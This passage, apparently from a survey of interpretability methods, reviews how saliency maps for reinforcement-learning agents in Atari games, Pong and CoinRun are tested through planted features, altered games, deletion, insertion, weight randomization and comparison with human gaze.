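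The human results make it unlikely that the variations are simply harder. But they don't show which feature each agent relied on, and Blüml and colleagues did not compare saliency maps with the results of the variations. If an agent does badly once the cars in Freeway stop, it may have timed its crossings by the traffic's movement, or it may have no useful response to a still road because it never saw one in training. Telling these explanations apart requires a variation designed to test one reading, as LazyEnemy is for Pong.

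## Tests on agents whose decisive feature is known

Atrey and colleagues started with saliency maps and tested people's interpretations of them. Researchers can also first establish that an agent depends on a particular feature, either by planting the feature or by changing the game and recording how the agent plays, and then check whether a map marks it. If the map misses the feature, the error is in the map, because the test doesn't require anyone to guess what a highlight means.

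### Planted features in image classifiers

Yang and Kim (2019) and Zhou and colleagues (2022) used this design for image classifiers. As Huber and colleagues describe it, researchers add artificial features to a set of natural images so that a model can classify the images perfectly only by using those features. They then score saliency methods by how well the maps locate the added features.

High accuracy shows that a classifier uses a planted feature only if nothing else in the images predicts the label. Suppose a researcher labels 10,000 photographs "A" or "B" by tossing a coin and paints a small square on every photograph labelled "A". A classifier that ignores the square will get about half of all new photographs right, so one that gets 99% right must use the square. But if the researcher keeps the labels "cat" and "dog" and paints the square on every cat photograph, 99% accuracy doesn't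 show that the classifier uses the square, because it could be recognizing cats.

A simple localization score is the share of a map's saliency that falls on the feature:

L = Σ_{p∈F} M_p / Σ_p M_p

where F is the set of the feature's pixels and M_p is the unsigned saliency of pixel p. A completely uniform map scores the feature's share of the image area. If the square covers 1% of the photograph, a score of 0.30 is therefore 30 times the uniform level. The score works only for photographs labelled "A". In the others, the classifier responds to the absence of the square, so there are no pixels for the map to mark.

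Huber and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't obvious how to apply the design to agents. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made dataset to alter, and an agent doesn't classify images, so it is unclear how its long-term decisions should react to an artificial feature. For example, if a researcher added a square to Seaquest frames whenever a reward was near, the agent might use the square to estimate the state value but not to choose an action. Or it might ignore the square and still play well, because the enemies and divers remain visible.

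### Hint pixels in Atari frames

In their hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues avoided both difficulties by training agents to imitate a strong expert agent in three Atari games. Each possible action had its own position in the hint pixels, and only the position of the expert's most probable action was lit. The control agents got the same training with random hints.

The researchers stopped training after three million frames. By then, all the agents had average rewards at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the blur maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps of agents with real hints marked the hint pixels, although in some frames they also marked the ball.

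Learning to play a game by imitation resembles image classification, with the expert's play as the dataset and the expert's actions as the labels. The control agents are the best part of the design because their frames also contain hint pixels, so a method that simply marked bright dots or sharp edges would mark those pixels for both kinds of agent.

But the agents learned to copy an action in each frame, not to collect reward over time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an artificial feature should affect long-term decisions. A saliency method might highlight a hint that reveals the next action but miss a feature the agent uses to prepare for a reward many moves later.

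The hints were also easy to find because they were at the edge of the frame, away from the game's objects, and suited the blur method well. If a hint is a single bright pixel on a dark strip, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels almost deletes it, reducing its peak brightness to about 2%. A missile next to a ship would be a harder test.

Greydanus and colleagues did not measure how much the agents relied on the hints. They could have given the trained agents wrong hints and counted how often the agents followed them. A highlight on the ball would probably be an error if an agent followed nearly all the wrong hints, but it might be correct if the agent often ignored them. They also present the result as pictures, without a localization score. The experiment supports the blur method but gives no reason to prefer it to gradient or object maps, which they don't show for the same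 agents.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Agents can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, as Pong agents did when they came to depend on the opponent's paddle. The paddle's height correlates almost perfectly with the ball's, which made the shortcut available but doesn't show that agents used it. The paddle may also be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen. Delfosse and colleagues found evidence that pixel-based agents used the shortcut when they ran a test with the opponent hidden. The agents' average score fell from 16.4 points to the level of random play, which is −20.7 in the normal game.

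Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a suspected case in a custom version of Pong. One programmed opponent followed the ball only while it was approaching, and another followed it all the time. Agents trained against the second learned a significantly better policy, often winning with 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper suggests that these agents used the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball was, and describes them as unsuitable for playing against people. This comparison is weaker evidence than a test that hides the paddle, because an opponent that moves all the time may simply be easier to beat.

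The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made of such agents pass by the standard of the hint-pixel experiment, because the opponent's paddle was among the highlighted objects. But viewers could not have learned from the maps that the agents were using the paddle in place of the ball. Blüml and colleagues say that such maps mislead viewers into thinking the agent attends to everything relevant, and that only changing the environment can expose the shortcut. The second claim is too strong, since Hilton and colleagues edited a CoinRun agent's network to show what the agent depended on.

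The Pong study has no equivalent of the control agents with random hints. A second pixel-based agent could serve as a control if it were trained against an opponent that moves at random, so that the opponent's paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. If both agents were then given the same ordinary Pong frames, the opponent's paddle should be less salient for the second agent. It might still be somewhat salient, because its position could help the agent decide where to aim.

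*JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified set of Atari-style games, includes the version of Pong needed to train such an agent. It also has several versions that could be used to test what an agent relies on.

| Change to Pong | What stays the same | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent moves at random | All objects are visible | The agent used the paddle as a sign of the ball's height |
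| Opponent stops after returning the ball | All objects are visible | The agent used the paddle while the ball was approaching |
| Opponent moves to a different horizontal position | It still defends against the ball | The agent expects the paddle in its usual column |
| Score display always shows zero | The ball and paddles behave normally | The agent depends on the display |

No single row is conclusive. Blüml and colleagues warn that a lower score may reflect a general inability to adapt rather than a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut would be much stronger if an agent did badly when the opponent stopped following the ball but coped with the other changes.

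### The coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. The only reward comes from collecting a coin. The levels vary, but the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" are equally good strategies in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level by putting it in random places that the character could reach. The trained agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result with coins in the middle of the level.

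Both papers also changed the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the coins in training were randomly placed. In the replication, an agent trained with coins spread over just the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The coin's fixed position therefore probably caused the shortcut.

How often an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because a character that runs to the right may touch the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a baseline that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of the levels. The standard trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and *CoinRun* suggests this may be because it avoided monsters and lava and didn't get stuck. Another agent, which had first explored 50 of the test levels without receiving any reward information,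 got the coin 71.70% of the time, so the standard agent's result was not the best possible.

Researchers proved this shortcut by moving the coin and counting what happened, so the proof does not depend on a saliency map. The correct map depends on the output it explains. A map of the policy should leave the coin mostly dark if the agent runs past it. A map of the state value may correctly mark the coin, because in training a visible coin meant the reward was close. The state value of Hilton and colleagues' agent rose when the network falsely detected a coin in a background shape. A reader could easily take a bright coin on a value map as a sign that the agent was trying to reach it.

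It is harder to say what the policy map should mark instead. An agent that always runs right doesn't need any pixels to choose its direction, only to decide when to jump. Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in a maze game, where an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. This habit may not correspond to any object on the screen, so a localization score can only penalize a map for marking the cheese, not reward it for finding the habit.

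The two kinds of CoinRun agent could serve as a matched pair for testing maps. One would train with the coin always at the end of the level, and the other with coins spread over the rightmost 20%. Both would learn from reward, which would meet the objection by Huber and colleagues, and behavioural tests would confirm which one pursued the coin. On identical frames, a good policy map should mark the coin only for the second agent. The coin would have to affect the choice of action in these frames, for example by sitting on a ledge above the character, because running right is the best action for both agents when the coin lies straight ahead.

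### Localization scores by kind of map

The study by Beylier and colleagues appears to come closest to a benchmark of this kind for agents, although they did not design it as one. The recolouring test showed which of their Breakout agents rely on how the bricks look, so the features these agents depend on are partly known.

All four saliency methods that Beylier and colleagues tested found the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, the agents that depended on them. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad has the weakest result because it gave the bricks the largest share of saliency. The researchers suggest that saliency from the ball or score display spreads into the bricks and that averaging amplifies it. But the test shows only that A2C and PPO don't depend on the bricks' colour. They may still use the bricks' positions, in which case SmoothGrad's larger share would not necessarily be wrong.

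The scores from custom Pong, where only LRP kept the background's share of saliency below 60%, are even harder to use for a ranking. Most of a Pong frame is background, so a map can have 60% of its saliency there and still concentrate heavily on the objects. If the objects cover 5% of the frame and receive 35% of the saliency, their share is seven times what it would be in a uniform map.

Another disadvantage of the blur method is that it spreads saliency beyond small objects, even when it identifies the right one. Suppose an agent depends only on a 2-by-2-pixel ball, and its output changes in proportion to how strongly the ball is blurred. With the usual mask and squared scores, only about 5% of the saliency falls on the ball and the rest falls on the background.

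Beylier and colleagues did not test object maps. An object map assigns saliency only to detected objects, so it would score 100% against a mask of all those objects even if it ranked them in completely the wrong order.

### Why a mask drawn by a researcher is not ground truth

A mask of "relevant objects" records what a person considers important for the task. In Pong, a researcher might reasonably include the agent's own paddle and the ball. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if the agent mainly relies on the opponent's paddle.

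| | Opponent's paddle | Own paddle | Ball | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent depends on | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Correct map | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Incorrect map | 0% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The incorrect map scores higher because it matches the researcher's expectations. Adding the opponent's paddle to the mask doesn't help, since both maps then score 100%. Similarly, most people would include the coin in a mask for CoinRun, and a benchmark based on that mask would penalize a correct policy map of an agent that ignores the coin.

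A mask can't represent some features. Beylier and colleagues note that object labels may obscure relations such as distances and velocities. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues could read as decision trees used the vertical distance between the paddles, which is a property of the pair. A map that marked both paddles would be correct, but it could equally describe an agent that used their positions separately.

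The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the image. Beylier and colleagues studied the task of parking a remote-controlled car, and labelled the same 100 observations at four levels of detail, from whole objects such as the car to its individual geometric parts. They then introduced random errors into the labels and measured how much the saliency profile changed. Removing an object changed the profile more when the labels were coarse, while giving one object another's name changed it more when the labels were finest. They tested only one agent, and they advise caution at the finest level because the saliency map may not have enough resolution.

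The information an agent needs can also change while the objects stay the same. In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues made the ball faster but not the paddles. Agents trained on this version showed more saliency on their own paddle than on the opponent's, possibly because a faster ball leaves less room for error. This finding rests on LRP maps of three agents, without a separate test of what the agents used. If the maps are right, the same mask would be too crude to describe both versions of the game.

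A mask can serve as ground truth only if the agent's behaviour supports it. Changing an object inside the mask should change what the agent does, and changing something outside it should not. The Breakout study made both checks, and its results for DQN and QR-DQN give some support to a mask that includes the bricks but not the score display. These checks cover whole games, so to score a map of one frame, the researcher also has to show that the object matters at that moment. A Pong agent, for example, may rely on the opponent's paddle while the ball is approaching but not once the ball is on its way back.

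## Tests that remove pixels or randomize the network

Researchers can run deletion, insertion and weight randomization tests automatically on any trained agent and on thousands of frames, because these tests don't require prior knowledge of the agent's habits, as tests with planted features or altered games do. Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in the order the saliency map ranks them and measure how the agent's output changes. Weight randomization tests randomize the network's weights and measure how the map changes.

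### Deletion and insertion

Deletion treats a saliency map as a ranking of pixels:

1. Run the network on the original frame and record the output that the map explains.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, for example by painting them black.
3. Run the network again and record the new output.
4. Continue down the ranking until the frame is empty or a set share of it is gone.

Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and the output should fall quickly if the map ranks the pixels well. For image models, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures the area under the curve of the output against the share of pixels removed, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The output should rise quickly, so a higher score is better.

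A related score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula as

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) ⟨ Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ⟩

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, the sum runs from k = 1 to L, f is the output and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. An example with invented numbers shows how two maps of the same frame would score.

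| Map | Original output | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average output | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Map A is better because the region it ranks first matters most. The average output and the AOPC add up to the original output, so a high AOPC and a low deletion curve indicate the same thing. The scores differ mainly in what each step removes. AOPC removes square blocks of neighbouring pixels, while deletion removes pixels strictly in order of saliency, even if they are scattered (*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, 2022).

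Researchers can also remove the least relevant pixels first, and the output should then fall slowly. This version reveals when a map ranks one important object highly but ranks another with the background.

### Weight randomization

A map may look convincing because it traces the objects in the image, whatever the network has learned about them. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2018, using image classifiers. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies it to agents:

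1. Make a map of a frame with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same frame.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original one.

A faithful map should change considerably at each step, because each step removes more of what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some gradient-based maps of classifiers hardly depended on the weights, and a 2020 study by Sixt and colleagues found the same for some methods with modified propagation rules.

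Huber and colleagues used three measures of similarity, which compared how two maps rank the pixels, their local structure, and the directions of their edges. They compared each original map with both the new map and a sign-reversed copy of it, and kept the higher similarity. Otherwise, a map that marked the same regions with opposite signs would count as completely different. As a check, they compared pairs of random maps, whose average similarity was below 0.04 on every measure.

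In tests on 1,000 frames from each of four games, the maps from most perturbation methods clearly depended on the network's weights. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, but replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, so the problem was in the scoring formula.

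The algebra of a random layer suggests why. The output layer computes z = Wh (plus a constant), where h is the activity of the last hidden layer. If blurring a region changes h by Δh, the blur score is ½‖WΔh‖². For random weights with mean zero and variance σ², and n actions, the average of this score is

½ n σ² ‖Δh‖²

With random output weights, the map therefore tends to show how strongly each region disturbs the hidden layer, and the trained weights seem to produce a similar map. The change in a single action's Q-value is wₐ · Δh, which can be large, zero or negative for the same disturbance Δh, depending on that action's weights wₐ.

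LIME also seemed to fail, but only on the measure that compares edges. All LIME maps of a frame use the same superpixels, so they have hard edges in the same places even if the scores change completely. The other two measures showed that the scores did change, so Huber and colleagues attribute the apparent failure to the measure, which seems right.

Passing the randomization test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A program that used the weights as the seed for random noise would pass easily, because its "maps" would change each time the weights were randomized, but they would explain nothing. The test can therefore rule out a method but can't rank the methods that pass. Huber and colleagues use it to rule out methods and don't tune their maps to do well on it.

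Beylier and colleagues followed saliency profiles over training, starting from random weights. This provides a check similar to step-by-step randomization but in the opposite direction, and it doesn't isolate the output layer.

### Sundar's comparison on Ms. Pac-Man

Sundar (2018) scored gradient, perturbation and object maps of the same agent, a small DQN trained to play Ms. Pac-Man. His perturbation map was Fong and Vedaldi's optimized mask. For each map, he went through the pixels in ranked order, replaced the 9 by 9 block around each one, and recorded the softmax probability of the agent's chosen action after each replacement. He then averaged the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) across all frames of one game.

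| Map | Result |
|---|---|
| Object map | Highest score, rising steadily as more blocks disappeared |
| Optimized mask | Close to the object map in the first steps |
| Guided backpropagation | Slightly above the plain gradient, but negative in some middle steps |
| Plain gradient | Low, and negative in some middle steps |
| Grad-CAM | Lowest, and negative in some later steps |

Under the formula, a negative score means that the chosen action's share rose on average when the test removed the pixels the map ranked as important. Sundar also describes the score as a comparison with a random ranking, so a negative score could instead mean that the map did worse than chance. Either reading counts against the gradient methods. He suggests that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation score poorly because they describe only the effects of very small changes, which is plausible, since each step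 of the test makes a large change.

The result comes from one game, one agent and one episode. Sundar publishes curves without a table of scores or a measure of spread. Neighbouring frames of an episode are very similar, so averaging over all of them provides less evidence than averaging over the same number of independent frames would.

The 9 by 9 blocks may also favour object maps. A single noisy pixel in an empty part of a gradient map uses up a step, while a map that marks entire objects places its early blocks on objects. The blocks also hide any advantage of a more precise map, because a highlight four pixels from a pellet still removes the pellet. But the blocks may also put object maps at a disadvantage, because the blocks around neighbouring pixels overlap. Unless Sundar skipped the overlaps, an object map would have removed less of the screen in the same number of steps.

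The two leading methods also resemble the test, because both delete parts of the image and the gradient methods do not. Sundar's ranking is good evidence that object maps predict the effect of removing parts of a Ms. Pac-Man screen, but weaker evidence that they describe the agent's computation better in general.

### Five perturbation methods on four games

Huber and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2022, though only of perturbation methods. They tested occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME on DQNs that played Breakout and Space Invaders well and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man badly. They used 1,000 frames per game and scored the maps by insertion, because they considered deletion too similar to how perturbation maps are made. Each step uncovered 84 pixels, so 84 steps restored the whole frame.

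They scored every map in four ways, combining two starting frames with two outputs. The starting frame was either black or filled with random noise. The output was either the Q-value of the chosen action, used as a measure of the state value, or its advantage, used as a measure of the choice of action.

The Q-values also differed in scale, with some Ms. Pac-Man frames around 1 and others around 50, so a few frames could dominate the average. One remedy is to rescale each curve to run from 0 for the covered frame to 1 for the original, but this turns the curve upside down if the covered frame has the higher Q-value, so that a rise in the output counts as a fall. In a trial with 28 versions of occlusion, this rescaling produced standard deviations of up to 48.56 for Q-values and 165.20 for advantages. Huber and colleagues instead left advantages unscaled and divided Q-values by their original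 value, which kept the standard deviation of the Q-values between 1.14 and 2.06.

They also tuned the methods before comparing them, testing 4,918 combinations of settings. To save time, they used ten frames chosen to represent a whole stream of Ms. Pac-Man play. For 28 versions of occlusion, the ranking on these ten frames correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking on all 1,000. For the final comparison, they took the best settings that needed no more than three seconds per map. This limit excluded some strong candidates. Occlusion with single-pixel patches scored 6.76 in tuning but took 10.94 seconds, while two-pixel patches scored 2.33 in 2.80 seconds.

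After the first results, Huber and colleagues added versions with a different replacement value. The table gives average insertion scores for Ms. Pac-Man; higher scores are better.

| Map | Q-value, black start | Advantage, black start | Q-value, noise start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
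| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, best of three segmentations | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With a matching replacement value, occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA is best for the advantage. The Ms. Pac-Man maps fit this division, since all the other methods frequently marked the score display but none of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected did.

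The replacement value matters at least as much as the method. Changing occlusion from black to grey reverses its results. The black version scores below a random map when the test replaces pixels with noise, and the grey version does so when the test replaces them with black. This may be because mid-grey is the average of the random noise, so both give the network a similar overall brightness. Huber and colleagues consider RISE the closest to a method that suits all four tests, but it scored considerably lower than occlusion or SARFA did when their replacement value matched the test's.

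The table shows how far the pattern extends to the other games. Each cell gives the best map and its score, with the random map's score in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black start | Advantage, black start | Q-value, noise start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | Occlusion, black: 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA, black: 1.22 (0.16) | Occlusion, grey: 3.54 (0.88) | SARFA, blur: 0.73 (0.40) |
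| Space Invaders | LIME: 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA, black: 0.59 (0.13) | Occlusion, grey: 0.07 (−1.10) | Occlusion, grey: 1.04 (0.89) |
| Breakout | LIME: 7.48 (2.13) | LIME: 0.71 (0.07) | LIME: −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE: 0.85 (−0.76) |

The results for Frostbite match the pattern in Ms. Pac-Man, those for Space Invaders match it partly, and those for Breakout don't match it at all. Huber and colleagues don't explain the Breakout results. One possible explanation is that they chose the settings on frames from Ms. Pac-Man, where a two-pixel patch removes a pellet, but the same patch removes only a small part of Breakout's brick wall. LIME's superpixels can cover whole groups of bricks.

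In the first round of tests, random maps scored highest for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the insertion started from noise. They led by only 0.02 in each game, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2, so no method did better than chance. The later versions with grey patches and blur scored higher than the random maps, but by only 0.15 in Space Invaders.

Some of the high scores are also odd. After the division, every Q-value curve ends at 1, because the last frame is the original. If the area is on the usual scale from an empty frame to a full one, a score of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the partly uncovered frames had, on average, several times the Q-value of the original. A map can therefore score well by uncovering the things that raise the Q-value and leaving the dangers covered, although an ideal map of the original frame would also have to include the dangers.

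### Deletion while the agent plays

Helmboldt's 2022 master's thesis compared gradient and perturbation maps on Breakout and measured the score of whole games instead of a single output. At every time step, his program made a map of the real frames, painted the highest-ranked pixels black and let the agent choose its action from the altered frames. He ran one game per method at each deletion level between 0 and 10%.

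Helmboldt used two DQNs with the same design, one averaging 38 points and the other 380. During training, only the stronger agent received a signal marking a lost life as the end of an episode. He recorded the share of pixels that a method had to delete before the agent's performance fell below 5% of normal. For the strong agent, random play scores at or below about this level in 99% of games.

The first two columns of results give the deletion level at which performance first fell below the threshold. The last column gives the approximate level from which the strong agent's performance mostly stayed below that threshold.

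| Map | Weak agent, first fall | Strong agent, first fall | Strong agent, lasting fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Never | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Never | Never | Never |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| LIME, Quickshift segments | Never | 1.4% | 4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 2.0% | 4.6% | 8% |

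LRP clearly does best on both measures. The 0.5% for the strong agent is about 35 pixels of an 84 by 84 frame, fewer than half the pixels in one of Sundar's blocks, so his test would have hidden much of this precision.

The order of the other methods is less certain. Helmboldt ranks them by the first fall and concludes that RISE is the best perturbation method and that the plain gradient is better than Guided Grad-CAM. By the lasting fall, Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM both rank above RISE and the plain gradient. Each level was tested with just one game, so an unlucky game can produce a first fall. The weak agent's results varied so much that it sometimes scored twice as high as normal with pixels missing.

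LRP did well because its highest-ranked pixels were the ball and parts of the paddle. But any Breakout player has to see the ball, so a program that always marked it, without using the network, would probably do about as well. Helmboldt's test includes neither this control nor a random map, so it shows that LRP finds something the game requires, but not that it finds anything particular to these agents. The ball-marking program would immediately fail weight randomization, which is a good reason to use both tests.

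When the patch of bricks that the perturbation method RISE marked on the right of the wall was deleted, the strong agent's performance collapsed. The ball and paddle were still visible, and a person would play on without difficulty. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use the bricks as reference points. The recolouring experiment by Beylier and colleagues supports at least the claim that DQNs depend on how the bricks look. However, black gaps in the wall may also confuse the agent because it rarely saw such walls in training. Deleting a random patch of bricks of the same size would show whether the bricks RISE marked matter more than others.

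SmoothGrad failed for a different reason. Its maps mostly marked the empty space below the bricks, which is already black, so deleting those pixels changed nothing. Helmboldt suspects that the added noise fills this space with bright specks and that the network responds to them. The map may correctly show that the agent would react to something bright in that area, but painting it black can't test this.

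Gradient and perturbation maps marked different areas, and removing the pixels marked by either kind could ruin the agent's play, so Helmboldt recommends using LRP together with RISE. Using one map of each type makes sense for finding features to test. But the results don't show that the two maps together find every feature the agent uses, because features that substitute for each other could be missing from both.

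### How long the maps take

Run time matters for these tests because each frame needs a new map. Huber and colleagues timed their methods on a single GTX Titan X graphics card.

| Map | Setting | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | Patches of 1, 2 and 4 pixels | 10.94, 2.80 and 0.69 |
| Blur method | Radius of 1, 3 and 10 pixels | 22.84, 2.62 and 0.31 |
| SARFA, blur | Radius of 1, 3 and 10 pixels | 23.70, 2.77 and 0.32 |
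| RISE | 1,000 and 3,000 masks | 1.54 and about 5 |
| LIME, slowest settings | SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb segments | 3.87, 12.50 and 33.64 |

The running time of occlusion and RISE is almost exactly proportional to the number of altered frames, at about 1.6 milliseconds per frame. SARFA's more complicated formula adds very little to the running time of the blur. LIME's running time depends mainly on the number of segments.

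Gradient maps take far less time to compute than perturbation maps. Helmboldt found them about 30 times faster on his own computer, and each took less than 1/24 of a second, fast enough to show during play. The factor of 30 applies to his settings, which included 8,000 masks for RISE and 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. For a video of 2,000 frames, occlusion with two-pixel patches would take over an hour and a half at the speed that Huber and colleagues measured, while a gradient method taking 1/24 of a second per frame would need less than a minute and a half.

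### Perturbation maps judged by perturbation

Deletion and insertion are partly circular as tests of perturbation maps. Black occlusion ranks pixels by how much the output changes when they are blacked out, and deletion with black then scores that ranking by the same kind of change. In the extreme case, a researcher could search directly for the removal order that gives the best deletion score. No map could score higher on deletion, but this one would describe only how the network responds to black pixels.

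The test is only partly circular, because occlusion removes one patch at a time while deletion removes more and more of the image. For the toy agent, a method that tests single pixels will miss the ball, and deletion can reveal the mistake because the output doesn't fall until both ball pixels are gone. Insertion differs more from occlusion, since it starts with an empty frame. But the reversal between black and grey in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues shows that insertion is partly circular too.

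Circularity is less of a problem if the replacement value suits the question the test is meant to answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, painting a pellet black produces a screen that could occur in the game, because pellets disappear when Ms. Pac-Man eats them. A good score with black therefore supports the claim that the map shows which objects' presence matters. Random noise has no comparable meaning in the game, so it's hard to say what a map that scores well with noise gets right about ordinary play.

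A gradient map can give the derivative exactly and still score poorly on a deletion test, because the derivative describes the effect of very small changes and deletion makes large ones. A low score shows that the map is a poor guide to the effect of removing parts of the image, even if it was computed correctly.

*Poly-CAM* (2022), a paper on maps of image classifiers, warns that deletion and insertion are likely to produce images unlike any natural ones, and uses blurred replacements to reduce the problem. Comparing a map with a random one helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of lost information if both remove regions that are equally large and equally connected. The random maps in the Atari benchmark gave every pixel an independent score, so they change pixels scattered over the frame, whereas most real maps change patches.

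*Poly-CAM* calls looking at the maps the gold standard and concludes that these scores should never replace it. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* argues instead that a map should match the model, not human expectations. For agents, the second position is easier to defend. A person looking at Helmboldt's maps would have preferred the ones that marked the ball to the ones that marked a patch of bricks, although deleting those bricks ruined the agent's play.

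### How stable the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues examined the scores themselves. They argue that a measure of fidelity must be reliable to be valid, though a reliable one may still measure the wrong thing. They trained a small convolutional network to sort tiny colour photographs into ten categories. It reached 86% accuracy, and they applied four saliency methods to it. As controls, they used a simple edge detector, which ignores the network, and random orders of pixel removal.

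Tomsett and colleagues compared two versions of AOPC, which remove the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first, with a score called faithfulness. Faithfulness is the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the change in the output when only that pixel is changed. All these scores are supposed to measure fidelity, so they should broadly agree. Tomsett and colleagues also tested two ways of replacing pixels, with the average colour of the dataset or with random colours.

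One of their checks asks whether a score ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image. The statistic is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings that they observed and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. It is 1 if LRP, say, beats the plain gradient and every other method keeps its place on all images, and 0 if the order is random from one image to the next. Other checks ask whether images that are difficult for one method are also difficult for the others, and whether different scores agree about the same maps.

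They found that the scores varied widely, were sensitive to details such as the replacement value, and could be statistically unreliable for individual maps. The scores also didn't measure the same notion of fidelity. A published ranking of saliency methods may therefore change under another reasonable version of the test.

Tomsett and colleagues studied one classifier, but the results of Huber and colleagues extend the warning to agents. The choice between Q-value and advantage adds a source of disagreement that classifiers don't have. Huber and colleagues also report large variation between frames. In Breakout, LIME had the best average, 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6. They don't report how often each method scored best on individual frames, so a reader can't tell whether the method with the best average is likely to give the best map of a particular decision.

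ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) addresses the problem of strange images by retraining the network. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from all training images, trains a new network on what is left and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network has seen images with missing pixels, their strangeness no longer explains a poor result. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that ROAR scores a method as a whole, not an individual map, and takes a great deal of computation. An agent would be even harder to retrain fairly, because it collects its own experience. If the ball were removed, for example, the new agent might learn to follow the opponent's paddle, and its good score would be little evidence of whether the original agent needed the ball.

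Researchers would need maps known to be correct to check whether any of these scores is valid. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues could create such maps only for very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. Agents with known habits could make this check possible, such as a matched pair of Pong agents of which only one depends on the opponent's paddle. A valid deletion score should be higher for maps that mark the paddle, but only for that agent.

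## Comparison with human gaze, expert judgement and human understanding

Deletion and randomization tests need no human judgement. Other studies score a map by how well it matches where players look or what experts consider important. Some show people the maps and test whether they understand the agent better afterwards.

### Atari agents and eye tracking

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents and skilled players rely on the same parts of the screen. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and made saliency maps for the agents with the blur method. They left out gradient maps because these may highlight regions with no relevant objects, so the study can't show which kind of map is closest to human gaze.

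The human data come from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a dataset of eye movements and game actions from more than 117 hours of play in 20 games. Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, which makes players' eye movements rushed and inaccurate. The players in the dataset played a slower version that they could pause, and they scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning.

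Agents make mistakes that experts rarely make, so they reach screens for which there are no gaze recordings. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional network on the existing recordings to predict where a person would look in any frame. On recordings held back from training, the average correlation between predicted and real gaze was 0.562, ranging from 0.447 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.666 in Ms. Pac-Man. The main comparison is between saliency maps and predicted gaze, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the prediction.

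They compared the two on 100 frames per game, using two measures. If P is the agent's saliency map and Q the human map, the correlation coefficient is

CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P σ_Q)

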